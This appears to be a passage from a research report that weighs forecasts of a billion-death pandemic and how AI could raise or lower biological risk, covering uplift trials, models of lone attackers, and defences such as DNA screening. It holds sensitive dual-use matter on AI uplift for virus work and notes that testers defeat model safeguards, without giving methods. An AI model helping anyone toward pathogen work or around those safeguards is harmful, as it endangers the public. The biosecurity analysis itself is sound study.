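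The superforecasters' estimates are easier to reconcile. They expected about 0.19 attacks with at least 100,000 deaths and 0.68 laboratory escapes by 2050, and gave a 1.5% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. Only a small fraction of those events would need to become that large. Their estimate for attacks implies a chance of roughly 0.7% a year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median estimate from 46 specialists of a 0.3% chance a year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, without allowing for more capable AI.

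The two groups also disagree about timing. Clancy converted the forecasts for pandemics that kill 1% of humanity into annual rates. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' rate stays between 0.04% and 0.06% throughout the century. The experts' rate rises from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.05%, so nearly four fifths of their total risk comes before 2050. If the same timing applies to their 3% forecast for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, about 2.3 percentage points of it fall before 2050, in the years when a pandemic is most likely to arrive before AGI. Clancy warns that the changes between periods are small compared with the spread of opinion, so this is weak evidence.

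### Superforecasters or experts

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, especially about extinction. Weighting their 1.8% by three quarters and the experts' 3.85% by one quarter gives about 2.3%.

Clancy argues, in part, that people who are pessimistic about one subject seem to be pessimistic about unrelated ones. The XPT also asked how likely natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes were to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third of respondents most worried about AI gave this a 0.14% chance and the third least worried gave it 0.01%, though an opinion about AI should have almost no bearing on asteroids. Clancy finds it more plausible that pessimists become experts on catastrophe than that optimists become superforecasters, since superforecasters would lose points for too much optimism on ordinary questions.

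In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, the low ends to 1.23 and the high ends to 5.4. Clancy counts one actual attack, which fits the low ends best. But if the expected number had been 2.75, the chance of one attack or none would still have been about one in four. The count is therefore decent evidence against the high ends but little evidence about the midpoints.

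Clancy also relies on how well participants predicted one another's answers. Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, so the XPT rewarded people for accurately predicting the answers of other superforecasters and experts, because someone who understands opposing arguments should be able to predict the conclusions people draw from them. The superforecasters who did this best put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

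Hadshar gives a reason to discount this. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know one another's forecasting habits.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 short-range tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, found no correlation between people's accuracy on such questions and their beliefs about existential risk. These results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters because of their track records, but they don't support the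 experts' higher estimates either.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group changed the other's views much, despite months of argument and rewards for persuasiveness. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little risk of an embarrassing result to deter them. The forecasts date from October 2022, so they don't reflect anything learned about AI since then.

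### Metaculus and shares that add up to 115%

On Metaculus, anyone with an account can forecast. By late October 2025, 413 people had answered Tamay's question about a 10% fall in population over any five years before 2100, and their combined forecast was 35%. It had been 30% earlier, when 347 people had answered. Forecasts vary widely, and in August 2025 the range displayed beside the 35% was 10% to 60%.

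The 35% covers every cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) separates the causes by asking what will have caused a catastrophe if one happens. The latest available answers come from slightly different dates.

| Cause of the catastrophe, if one occurs | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 26% | 244 |
| AI | 25% | 468 |
| Biotechnology or bioengineered organisms | 22.8% | 225 |
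| Other risks | 20.6% | 33 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 183 |
| Total | 115.4% | |

Multiplying 35% by each share gives the chance that a catastrophe happens and has that cause. That chance is 8.0% for bioengineering and 3.2% for natural pandemics, or about 11% together. It is less than 1% for nanotechnology, which the Oxford participants in 2008 considered as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

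These shares add up to more than 100%, so they can all be right only if some disasters count under more than one cause, such as a war in which someone releases an engineered pathogen. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the AI question covers only catastrophes "resulting principally from" AI. If the other questions use the same rule, one catastrophe can hardly count twice, and at least some of the shares are too high.

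That can happen even if no single forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three people each split 100% evenly between two of three possible causes, and each rules out a different one. The median for each cause is then 50%, so the medians add up to 150%. Averages avoid the problem if the same people answer every question. For nuclear war, though, the average on Metaculus was 30.3%, higher than the median, so switching to averages might well increase the excess.

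Different people answer the different questions, which is probably more important. Metaculus had 468 forecasters on the AI question and 33 on the "other risks" question that Tamay added in 2021. People tend to answer questions about dangers that interest them, and someone who has never thought about nanotechnology has no reason to visit the nanotechnology question and enter a low number. Nobody has to look at all seven shares together and make them consistent.

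The excess explains little of the high figure for pandemics. Scaling all the shares down to total 100% reduces bioengineering from 8.0% to 6.9% and natural pandemics from 3.2% to 2.7%. The XPT's superforecasters gave a more coherent set of estimates: 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural disasters such as asteroids. These add up to 8%, a little less than the 9.05% they gave separately for a catastrophe of any kind.

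Metaculus can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. In September 2023 these weighted forecasts were 1.52% for bioengineered pathogens and 0.62% for natural pandemics, or about 2.1% together. All seven causes added up to 12.7%. This total is much lower than the unweighted one, and pathogens make up a smaller share of it, about 17% instead of 32%.

Few of the people who answered these questions will live to see them resolved. Tamay's question closes on 1 January 2100, when someone who answered it at 18 in 2018 would be about 100. On ordinary questions, the prospect of a score encourages people to look up evidence and update their numbers, but here a careless answer carries no penalty. Questions about extinction have the further problem that nobody would survive to receive points for predicting it. Tamay's question avoids this problem, because nine people in ten could survive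 a catastrophe of the size it describes.

Even in 2100, the outcome may do little to show which forecasts were better. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that survival would hardly help to decide between people who had put the risk from AI at 3% and people who had put it at 0.4%. Similarly, if no pandemic has killed a billion people by then, the evidence will favour a 2% forecast over a 15% forecast by a factor of only 1.15 (98% divided by 85%). If one has, the evidence will favour the 15% forecast by a factor of 7.5.

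### Two well-known estimates of other outcomes

Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is often quoted beside these numbers, but it is the chance of an existential catastrophe over the hundred years to 2120, as is his 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Thorstad, in *Exaggerating the risks*, argues that Ord offers far too little evidence for the 1 in 30.

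An engineered pandemic that permanently ended humanity's prospects would almost certainly kill a billion people. Ord's figure therefore implies a probability of at least 3.3% that an engineered pandemic kills a billion people by 2120. The full estimate is 3.3% divided by the chance that such a pandemic would go on to destroy civilisation. The XPT experts gave extinction a third of the probability of a catastrophe, which would raise the estimate to about 10%. The 2008 survey's ratio of one in five would raise it to about 17%. Metaculus forecasters give a 7% chance that a biological catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, which would raise it to nearly 50%.

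These conversions are somewhat too high, because Ord also counts collapses that leave many survivors, but they still show that his 1 in 30 implies a fairly extreme view of biological risk. With the superforecasters' ratio of one extinction in eighty catastrophes, the implied chance of a catastrophe would be well over 100%. A person can consistently accept both Ord's estimate and that ratio only if they expect most existential catastrophes to stop short of extinction.

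*The Precipice Revisited* reviews what has changed since Ord's book *The Precipice* but gives no new estimate of pandemic risk. COVID-19 vaccines arrived sooner than experts had expected, and Ord is hopeful about genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens and ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air. The discouraging developments are weak spending on preparations for the next pandemic, continuing research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and AI that could help more people misuse biology.

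Samotsvety's forecasts are for a much milder and sooner catastrophe, one that kills more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Besides the 22% for a natural pandemic, Samotsvety put biological weapons at 2.2% and unintended biological or chemical disasters at about 2.5%. Only three of the seven forecasters gave a number for each of these last two categories. Their numbers ranged from 2% to 2.5% for weapons and from 0.8% to 10% for accidents. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some events twice.

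For natural pandemics, a 22% chance over ten years is about 2.5% a year. If severity follows Marani and colleagues' power law from a million deaths a year upwards, the chance of a billion deaths before 2100 is about 1% if they all occur in one year and about 4% if they are spread over five. These rough estimates are close to the 1% to 3% from the historical curve, as expected, because they use the same curve's tail.

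### Why the figures run from 2% to 15%

| Source | Outcome | Natural | Engineered | Matches a billion-death pandemic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | At least a billion dead in one pandemic before 2100 | 5% | 10% | Yes, but with no five-year limit |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 0.8% | Very nearly |
| XPT biorisk experts, 2022 | The same | 0.85% | 3% | Very nearly |
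| Metaculus, unweighted, 2025 | Population falls 10% within five years, by 2100 | 3.2% | 8.0% | Nearly; slightly harder to meet |
| Metaculus, weighted by record, 2023 | The same | 0.6% | 1.5% | Nearly; slightly harder to meet |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | More than 1% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 3.6% | 4% | No, a tenth of the size |
| XPT biorisk experts, 2022 | The same | 8.1% | 10.25% | No, a tenth of the size |
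| Samotsvety, 2024 | More than a million dead in one of the next ten years | 22% | 2.2% for biological weapons | No, far smaller and sooner |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.01% | 3.3% | No, far worse |

Differences in definition explain very little of the spread among the sources that match. The time elapsed since 2008 also explains little of it, because adjusting for those years lowers the Oxford figure only from 14.5% to 12%.

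Engineered pathogens account for most of the gap between the superforecasters and the Oxford survey. The survey's estimate is four percentage points higher for natural pandemics and more than nine points higher for engineered ones. This is unsurprising, because the long record of epidemics limits which estimates for natural pandemics are reasonable.

The Metaculus figures differ from the XPT's for another reason. The superforecasters put the total risk of a catastrophe at 9% and attribute a fifth of it to pathogens. In the unweighted Metaculus forecasts, the total is 35% and pathogens account for just under a third of it. Most of the gap between the two pathogen risks, 2% and 11%, therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the century will be in general, and better evidence about disease would do little to resolve it.

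The way each group was selected probably affects its estimate too. The high figures come from people who chose to attend a conference on catastrophes or to answer questions about them online, while the lowest come from methods that favor people with good records on short-range questions. The superforecasters' figure and the weighted Metaculus figures agree at about 2%, but they are not independent confirmations, because both methods select for the same kind of skill. In the XPT, that skill was unrelated to people's beliefs about existential risk.

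The 2008 survey deserves the least weight, given its missing answers and its poor estimate for ordinary pandemics. The remaining estimates for engineered pandemics range from 0.8% to 8%. Adding a 2% estimate for natural pandemics, based on the historical record, gives a total of about 3% with the superforecasters' figure for engineered pandemics, 5% with the experts' and 10% with the unweighted Metaculus figure.

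## Whether AI raises or lowers pandemic risk

Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics vary widely, partly because nobody knows how many people will be able to make a dangerous pathogen later this century. AI could raise that number, but it could also improve defences against outbreaks. Researchers have tried to measure the danger more often than the benefit, and their studies almost always consider epidemics that would kill far fewer than a billion people.

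### Expert forecasts for 2028

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would change biological risk. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had gained one of thirteen abilities.

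The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. Some other AI abilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

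Experts do not appear to have raised their forecast to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that began after the o3 result. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The comparison is loose because these were different people, but it suggests that the experts who said 1.5% were imagining an AI as useful in a laboratory as its test score implied.

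In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to build a living virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their strongest models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk from AI.

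### From 100,000 deaths to a billion

These forecasts are about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, which is one ten-thousandth of a billion. Converting them into forecasts of a billion deaths requires estimating what share of these epidemics would go on to kill that many. If their severity varied as it has among natural epidemics, Marani and colleagues' curve implies that the share would be one in 500 for a billion deaths in one year and one in 160 for a billion deaths over five years.

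| Assumption about AI | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, per year | At least one from 2027 through 2099, at that rate | Billion-death pandemic in the same period, if severity follows the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline | 0.3% | 20% | 0.04–0.1% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Half of non-experts can build a virus | 1.25% | 60% | 0.2–0.6% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 25% | 0.06–0.2% |

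The last column is small even at 1.5% a year, and the experts would probably put it lower. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that forecasters in the same survey, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical curve implies. Righetti's tentative explanation is that a virus that could kill that many people may be very hard to design on purpose.

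The biorisk experts in the XPT gave a much higher figure, 3%, for an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. For that forecast to be right, about one in seven epidemics above 100,000 deaths would have to become that large at the baseline rate of 0.3% a year, or one in 36 at 1.5% a year. The newer survey covers only 2028, so both groups can be right if engineered pathogens become much deadlier after that. If they don't, at least one group is badly wrong about the largest pandemics.

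The relative increase in epidemic risk is easier to apply to billion-death pandemics than the absolute risk. If AI makes human-caused epidemics five times as common and the mix of mild and severe ones stays the same, human-caused pandemics that kill a billion people also become five times as common. But the mix could change in either direction. AI that helps beginners copy existing pathogens would probably add mostly smaller epidemics, while AI that helps skilled scientists design new ones could add some of the largest.

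### A model of lone attackers

Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, modelled the risk from individuals and very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the share who could build a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles, and the rate at which such people try. The last factor is the chance that a release causes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti puts that chance at 20%.

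In the baseline, about 89,000 people worldwide could build a virus, but so few of them would want to start an epidemic that the risk is only 0.15% a year. The main AI scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to build a virus and helps them plan an attack, with no new safeguards. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The risk rises less, about sevenfold to 1.0% a year, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists.

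The 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI, so they overlap a good deal. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and arrived at 0.1% and 0.6%. Since they had read Righetti's reasoning first, their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. Righetti thinks the rate of attempts is especially hard to estimate, because public records miss abandoned and foiled plots.

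The model's expected death tolls put an upper limit on the probability of a pandemic that kills a billion people, although the model doesn't estimate that probability. If such a pandemic has a yearly probability p, it adds p × 1 billion to the expected deaths per year. If the total is 14,000 a year, p can't be more than 0.0014%, even if smaller epidemics contributed nothing.

| Scenario | Epidemic from a lone attacker, per year | Expected deaths per year (90% range) | Ceiling on a billion-death pandemic, 2027 through 2099 | Ceiling at the top of the range |
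|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| AI teaches skills and helps with planning | 1.0% | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI or other tools also help discover new viruses | 1.3% | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) | 0.4% | 7% |

Help with discovery barely changes how often epidemics happen, but it nearly quadruples the expected deaths. These ceilings also depend on Righetti's death tolls, which are based on natural epidemics and include fewer very large tolls than Marani and colleagues' curve would give. Anyone who accepts the model must also accept the ceilings, but they don't measure how deadly an engineered pathogen could be. They also leave out governments, larger organisations and laboratory accidents.

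### Novices in the laboratory

The main AI scenario depends on uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than with other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reconstructing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and, apart from safety training, almost no guidance.

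The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it has a range of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

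Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, those with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have.

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
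|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard basic skills are to learn, but the groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Overall, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners do the work. In the earlier study, experts instead underestimated AI, expecting it to take at least five years longer than it did to match virologists on a test.

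After hearing the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who took a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold difference would only roughly double their estimate of the risk, to 0.7%, which makes sense if laboratory skill is just one of the obstacles. They expected the success rate with AI to be about 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

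### What newer models change

The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for one task, in which people had to choose a design on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so poor laboratory technique seemed to be the main problem. But only 29 had used a design and method that could have worked.

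By the new count, 12 of 29 people (41%) succeeded at the practical stage, rather than 12 of 56 (21%). Many failures came from wrong choices that the models could have helped people avoid. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. The 41% is a best case, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, a repeat of the trial with current models could easily show more uplift than the first, and the forecasters' 7% for 2026 may be too low.

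Other results from the second half of 2026 are less impressive. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59%, and the others scored between 34% and 47%. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) gave models the records of real research projects and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria.

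Both scores support the sceptics, because choosing and adapting experiments is a large part of research. But Reilly and colleagues graded the models against one laboratory's actual decisions, so a sensible alternative could score badly. They also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. An expert who can supply such hints would therefore get more out of these models than a beginner.

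AI can also reduce the need for manual skill by running the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI plans molecular biology experiments and operates the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some breakdowns, and its demonstrations used no cells or animals. OpenAI has tested how much laboratory work its GPT-6.2 Astra model can do alone, but only in simulation and with harmless organisms (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Neither example shows that a novice could do dangerous work, but both suggest that trials of people's manual skills could become less informative.

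### Who gains the most

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks the field has worried too much about novices. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he argued that people with some training gain the most from AI, because complete beginners fail even with good advice and the best-equipped state programmes can already do much of what they want. In studies by the AI company Anthropic, biologists with PhDs gained little from a model released in early 2025 but more from later models. Those studies graded written work, however, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that doing well on written work may not lead to success in the laboratory.

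Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and expected it to rise. That is several times the median from Parry and colleagues' survey, and closer to the 2025 panel's estimate for a more capable AI. Moulange also rejects the idea that nature sets the limit on how bad a disease can be, noting that scientists have used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria and outperform natural ones. This is some evidence that design can beat evolution at a narrow task, but little evidence on whether anyone could combine high fatality with easy spread among people.

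AI may also raise the risk of a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead to more biological experiments, including more ambitious ones and more by hobbyists or in poorly equipped laboratories. Even if each experiment stayed as safe as it is now, doubling the number of experiments would double the expected number of accidents. Most laboratory accidents are minor, and beginners are unlikely to be working with pathogens that could kill a billion people. Faster work at advanced laboratories is the larger concern for a pandemic of that size.

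### Reasons to doubt that AI matters much

The first published experiments found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one in which RAND researchers had 45 people plan imaginary attacks. Teams with AI and the internet showed no statistically significant advantage over teams with the internet alone. The AI models they used were far weaker than today's, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. Other doubts remain more relevant because they don't depend on what AI can do.

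Few people want to cause an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, in 2001, killed five people. If ability were the main constraint on attackers, the growing number of trained biologists should have led to more attacks. Righetti's model also puts the risk at about 1% a year even with nearly a million capable people, because few of them try.

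However, we can't determine how high the risk is from the absence of large attacks. If the risk were 1.5% a year, there would still be about a 69% chance of going 25 years without a human-caused epidemic. The record is good evidence against a risk of 10% or 20% a year, which hardly anyone proposes, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1.5%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that estimates of AI's effect on biological attacks have to rest mainly on experts' judgement, whereas forecasters of cyberattacks have decades of incidents to learn from. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between test scores and estimates of real risk. o3 succeeded on the virology test but the novices failed in the laboratory, which shows that the gap can be large.

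SecureBio's scientists think that some sceptics take too much comfort from the need for tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by practice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This is a good reason not to rely on inexperience to prevent small attacks, but it applies less to a billion-death pandemic, because the simplest misuse is unlikely to produce a pathogen worse than any in the historical record.

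These doubts justify a smaller increase than the fivefold increase in the 2025 study, at least for the models tested so far. After the trial, the forecasters who knew most about its results put the risk at 0.2% a year, hardly different from the risk without AI help. But that estimate is based on models more than a year old, and the reanalysis suggests that their errors were partly temporary. It seems reasonable to guess that the risk from engineered pathogens will double or triple over the next several years, with a real chance of a much larger increase.

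### Whether the risk rises before it falls

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues against the view, held by some, that developers should build very advanced AI quickly because it will end the danger from pandemics. Even AI that refuses to help with weapons would speed up biology in general, so the knowledge needed to make a pathogen that kills everyone would arrive sooner. If AI packed a century of discoveries into ten years, governments would have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred. The essay concludes that only an AI with near-total control over science could remove the danger, which would itself be frightening.

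The essay is about extinction. Its claim that no one today has the necessary knowledge is less certain for a billion deaths, which is a much lower threshold. The argument about speed applies to both outcomes and shows that AI would probably raise the annual risk, but the total risk for the century also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and what follows it.

Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people is 0.02% a year without AI, which gives 1.4% from 2027 through 2099. Suppose AI makes the yearly chance five times higher for a period, until better defences cut it to half its original level. If that period lasts ten years, the total is 1.6%, slightly more than without AI. If it lasts thirty years, the total is 3.4%, and if the defences never come, it is 7%. With these numbers, AI lowers the total risk through 2099 only if the period of higher risk is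 shorter than about eight years.

One reader objected that the essay assumes AI will speed up dangerous research but not the management of it. The same reader compared biology with computer security, where developers can give a powerful model to defenders first so that they can repair flaws before attackers gain access. Wiblin reports that Moulange supports a similar approach in biology, in which vaccine developers and disease-monitoring teams would get new models before the public.

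Staged release should help less in biology than in software. A company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Another reader thinks defenders have the advantage in computer security but doubted that they have it in biology. A few months' head start helps most with work that is mainly thinking, such as designing a vaccine or analysing data, and least with building stockpiles.

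A third reply was that developers and governments could do more than speed AI up or slow it down. They could also steer it towards monitoring and defence, for example by collecting data for those purposes. The reader who suggested this expected it to gain a lot of time but not to remove the danger permanently. In the calculation above, it would shorten the dangerous period or make the increase smaller, and either would lower the total.

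### Defences that matter for a billion deaths

Some defences, such as protections on AI models and checks on DNA orders, prevent outbreaks, while others limit how many people die in them. The 2025 study credited these protections and checks with removing most of the increase. Moulange says that protections on proprietary models have improved enormously, so that expert testers now need hours instead of minutes to defeat them. Protections on models that anyone can download remain fragile. When Transformer reported on this in early 2026, the United States didn't require companies to screen DNA orders, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would require it.

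The second group includes detection, vaccines and protective equipment. AI can help search genetic material in wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, including engineered ones that match nothing in existing databases. Several vaccines designed to protect against whole families of viruses are in mid- or late-stage clinical trials. Moulange suggests giving such vaccines in advance to armed forces and essential workers, so that society could keep running and attackers would have less to gain. Good masks and cleaner indoor air would help against most airborne diseases, even before anyone had identified the cause.

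Surveys about epidemics with 100,000 deaths probably understate the value of this second group. A contagious disease can kill 100,000 people before anyone has a vaccine, so faster vaccines would hardly change how often that happens. A billion deaths would take much longer, unless the disease spread extraordinarily fast. If AI helped cut the time to a widely available vaccine from a year to three months, it could prevent most of the deaths in the worst pandemics. The risk of a billion-death pandemic could then fall even as human-caused epidemics became more common.

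That depends on governments and companies using what AI makes possible. Testing a vaccine, producing it and winning public trust could all take longer than designing it. Transformer reports that the American government cut the staff of its health department by nearly 25% in 2025. David Manheim, who criticised earlier estimates of natural risk, told Transformer that most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. The harmful effects of AI will probably arrive before most of the protective ones, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while these defences need years of steady funding.

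## What past pandemics did to research and chip production

A pandemic could delay AGI by killing researchers, closing laboratories and offices, reducing funding or interrupting the supply of chips. No pandemic has killed 12% of the people in a modern industrial economy, so the evidence comes from much milder pandemics, the deaths of individual scientists and the Middle Ages. Most modern studies measure the effect of closures, but a pandemic that killed a billion people would do much of its damage in other ways.

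### Patents during the 1918 influenza

American cities responded to the 1918 influenza by closing schools, banning gatherings and isolating the sick, some for much longer than others. Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues (2020), in *Lockdowns and Innovation*, used these differences to test whether the restrictions harmed invention. They added up the days each kind of restriction was in force in 50 large cities, getting totals from 28 to 170 days, and used 90 days as the dividing line between short and long. They then counted patents by month of application from 1910 to 1926.

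Berkes and colleagues compared the change in patenting in cities with long restrictions with the change in other cities. If patenting rose 10% after September 1918 in the first group and 3% in the second, for example, the estimated effect of longer restrictions would be seven percentage points. This assumes that patenting would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups. They found similar trends in the two groups before the pandemic, and they adjusted for each city's seasonal pattern and for faster growth in some regions.

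Cities with long restrictions did not fall behind other cities in patenting during the pandemic, and afterwards they patented 7% to 12% more. The increase was about 20% for patents with several inventors and 6% for those with one, whereas the reverse would be expected if the restrictions had stopped inventors from working together. Berkes and colleagues suggest that longer restrictions reduced uncertainty and kept businesses intact, but they could not test this directly. They also point out that the most common restriction was closing schools, which does little to keep inventors apart.

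This study measures the effect of closures rather than deaths, because influenza struck both groups of cities and comparing them cancels out any harm the disease did everywhere. National figures also show little harm. Patent applications did not drop noticeably, and patenting rebounded from October and November 1918, when deaths peaked. But the First World War ended in those same weeks, which freed people and money for civilian work, and the influenza killed only about 0.65% of Americans.

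Other research that Berkes and colleagues cite suggests that the disease did more economic damage than the restrictions. Howard Bodenhorn found that output fell mainly when many people were dying and workers stayed away. Another study found that the disruption destroyed local businesses and slowed the growth of some cities for years. If so, the reassuring result about closures is a poor basis for predicting the effects of a pandemic nearly twenty times as deadly.

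Evidence on how lost funding affects research comes from the Great Depression rather than a pandemic. Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas found that firms near troubled banks patented less and moved towards safer, more incremental inventions. If a severe pandemic caused a financial crisis, it could have a similar effect on AI development, which depends on very large investments that take years to pay off.

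### Scientists during COVID-19

Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed scientists in the United States and Europe in April 2020, and some of the same team repeated the survey in January 2021. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) compares the two surveys, which had 6,982 responses from faculty and other heads of research projects. In April 2020 the average working week was 7.1 hours shorter than before the pandemic, a fall of 14%. By January the gap was 2.2 hours, or 4%.

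The number of new projects fell much more. About 9% of the scientists started no new project in 2019, compared with 27% in 2020. The third of respondents who worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change in their output. Among the rest, publications fell 9%, submissions 15% and new projects 36%. That meant about one fewer new project per scientist, down from the usual three a year. Counting only papers would have missed most of this decline, because scientists kept publishing work they had begun earlier.

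The second survey took place in January 2021, too early to show whether scientists abandoned those projects or started them a year later. The difference is large for AI timelines, because postponing a project delays it by months, while abandoning it may mean losing the idea. Participation was also voluntary, and people whose work had suffered may have been more likely to respond.

These surveys mostly measure closures and their side effects. In *COVID-19 and the academy* (Johnson, Feeney and colleagues, 2021), 93% of the American biologists, biochemists and engineers surveyed named university closures as a harm. Gao and colleagues did not ask about illness, but they found the largest declines in new projects among women and parents of young children, a pattern that lost childcare probably explains better than infection does.

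Gao and colleagues found that new projects declined by similar amounts in nearly all fields, whether or not they needed laboratories, so working at a computer may have given researchers little protection. Missing contact with colleagues may be part of the reason. Outside COVID-19 research, the share of co-author pairs who had never published together before fell by about 5% in 2020. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects* reports a survey of 797 junior researchers, of whom 42% spent less time on research than before the pandemic and 30% spent more. Among the 27 in mathematical sciences, only six spent less time and ten spent more, but that sample is tiny.

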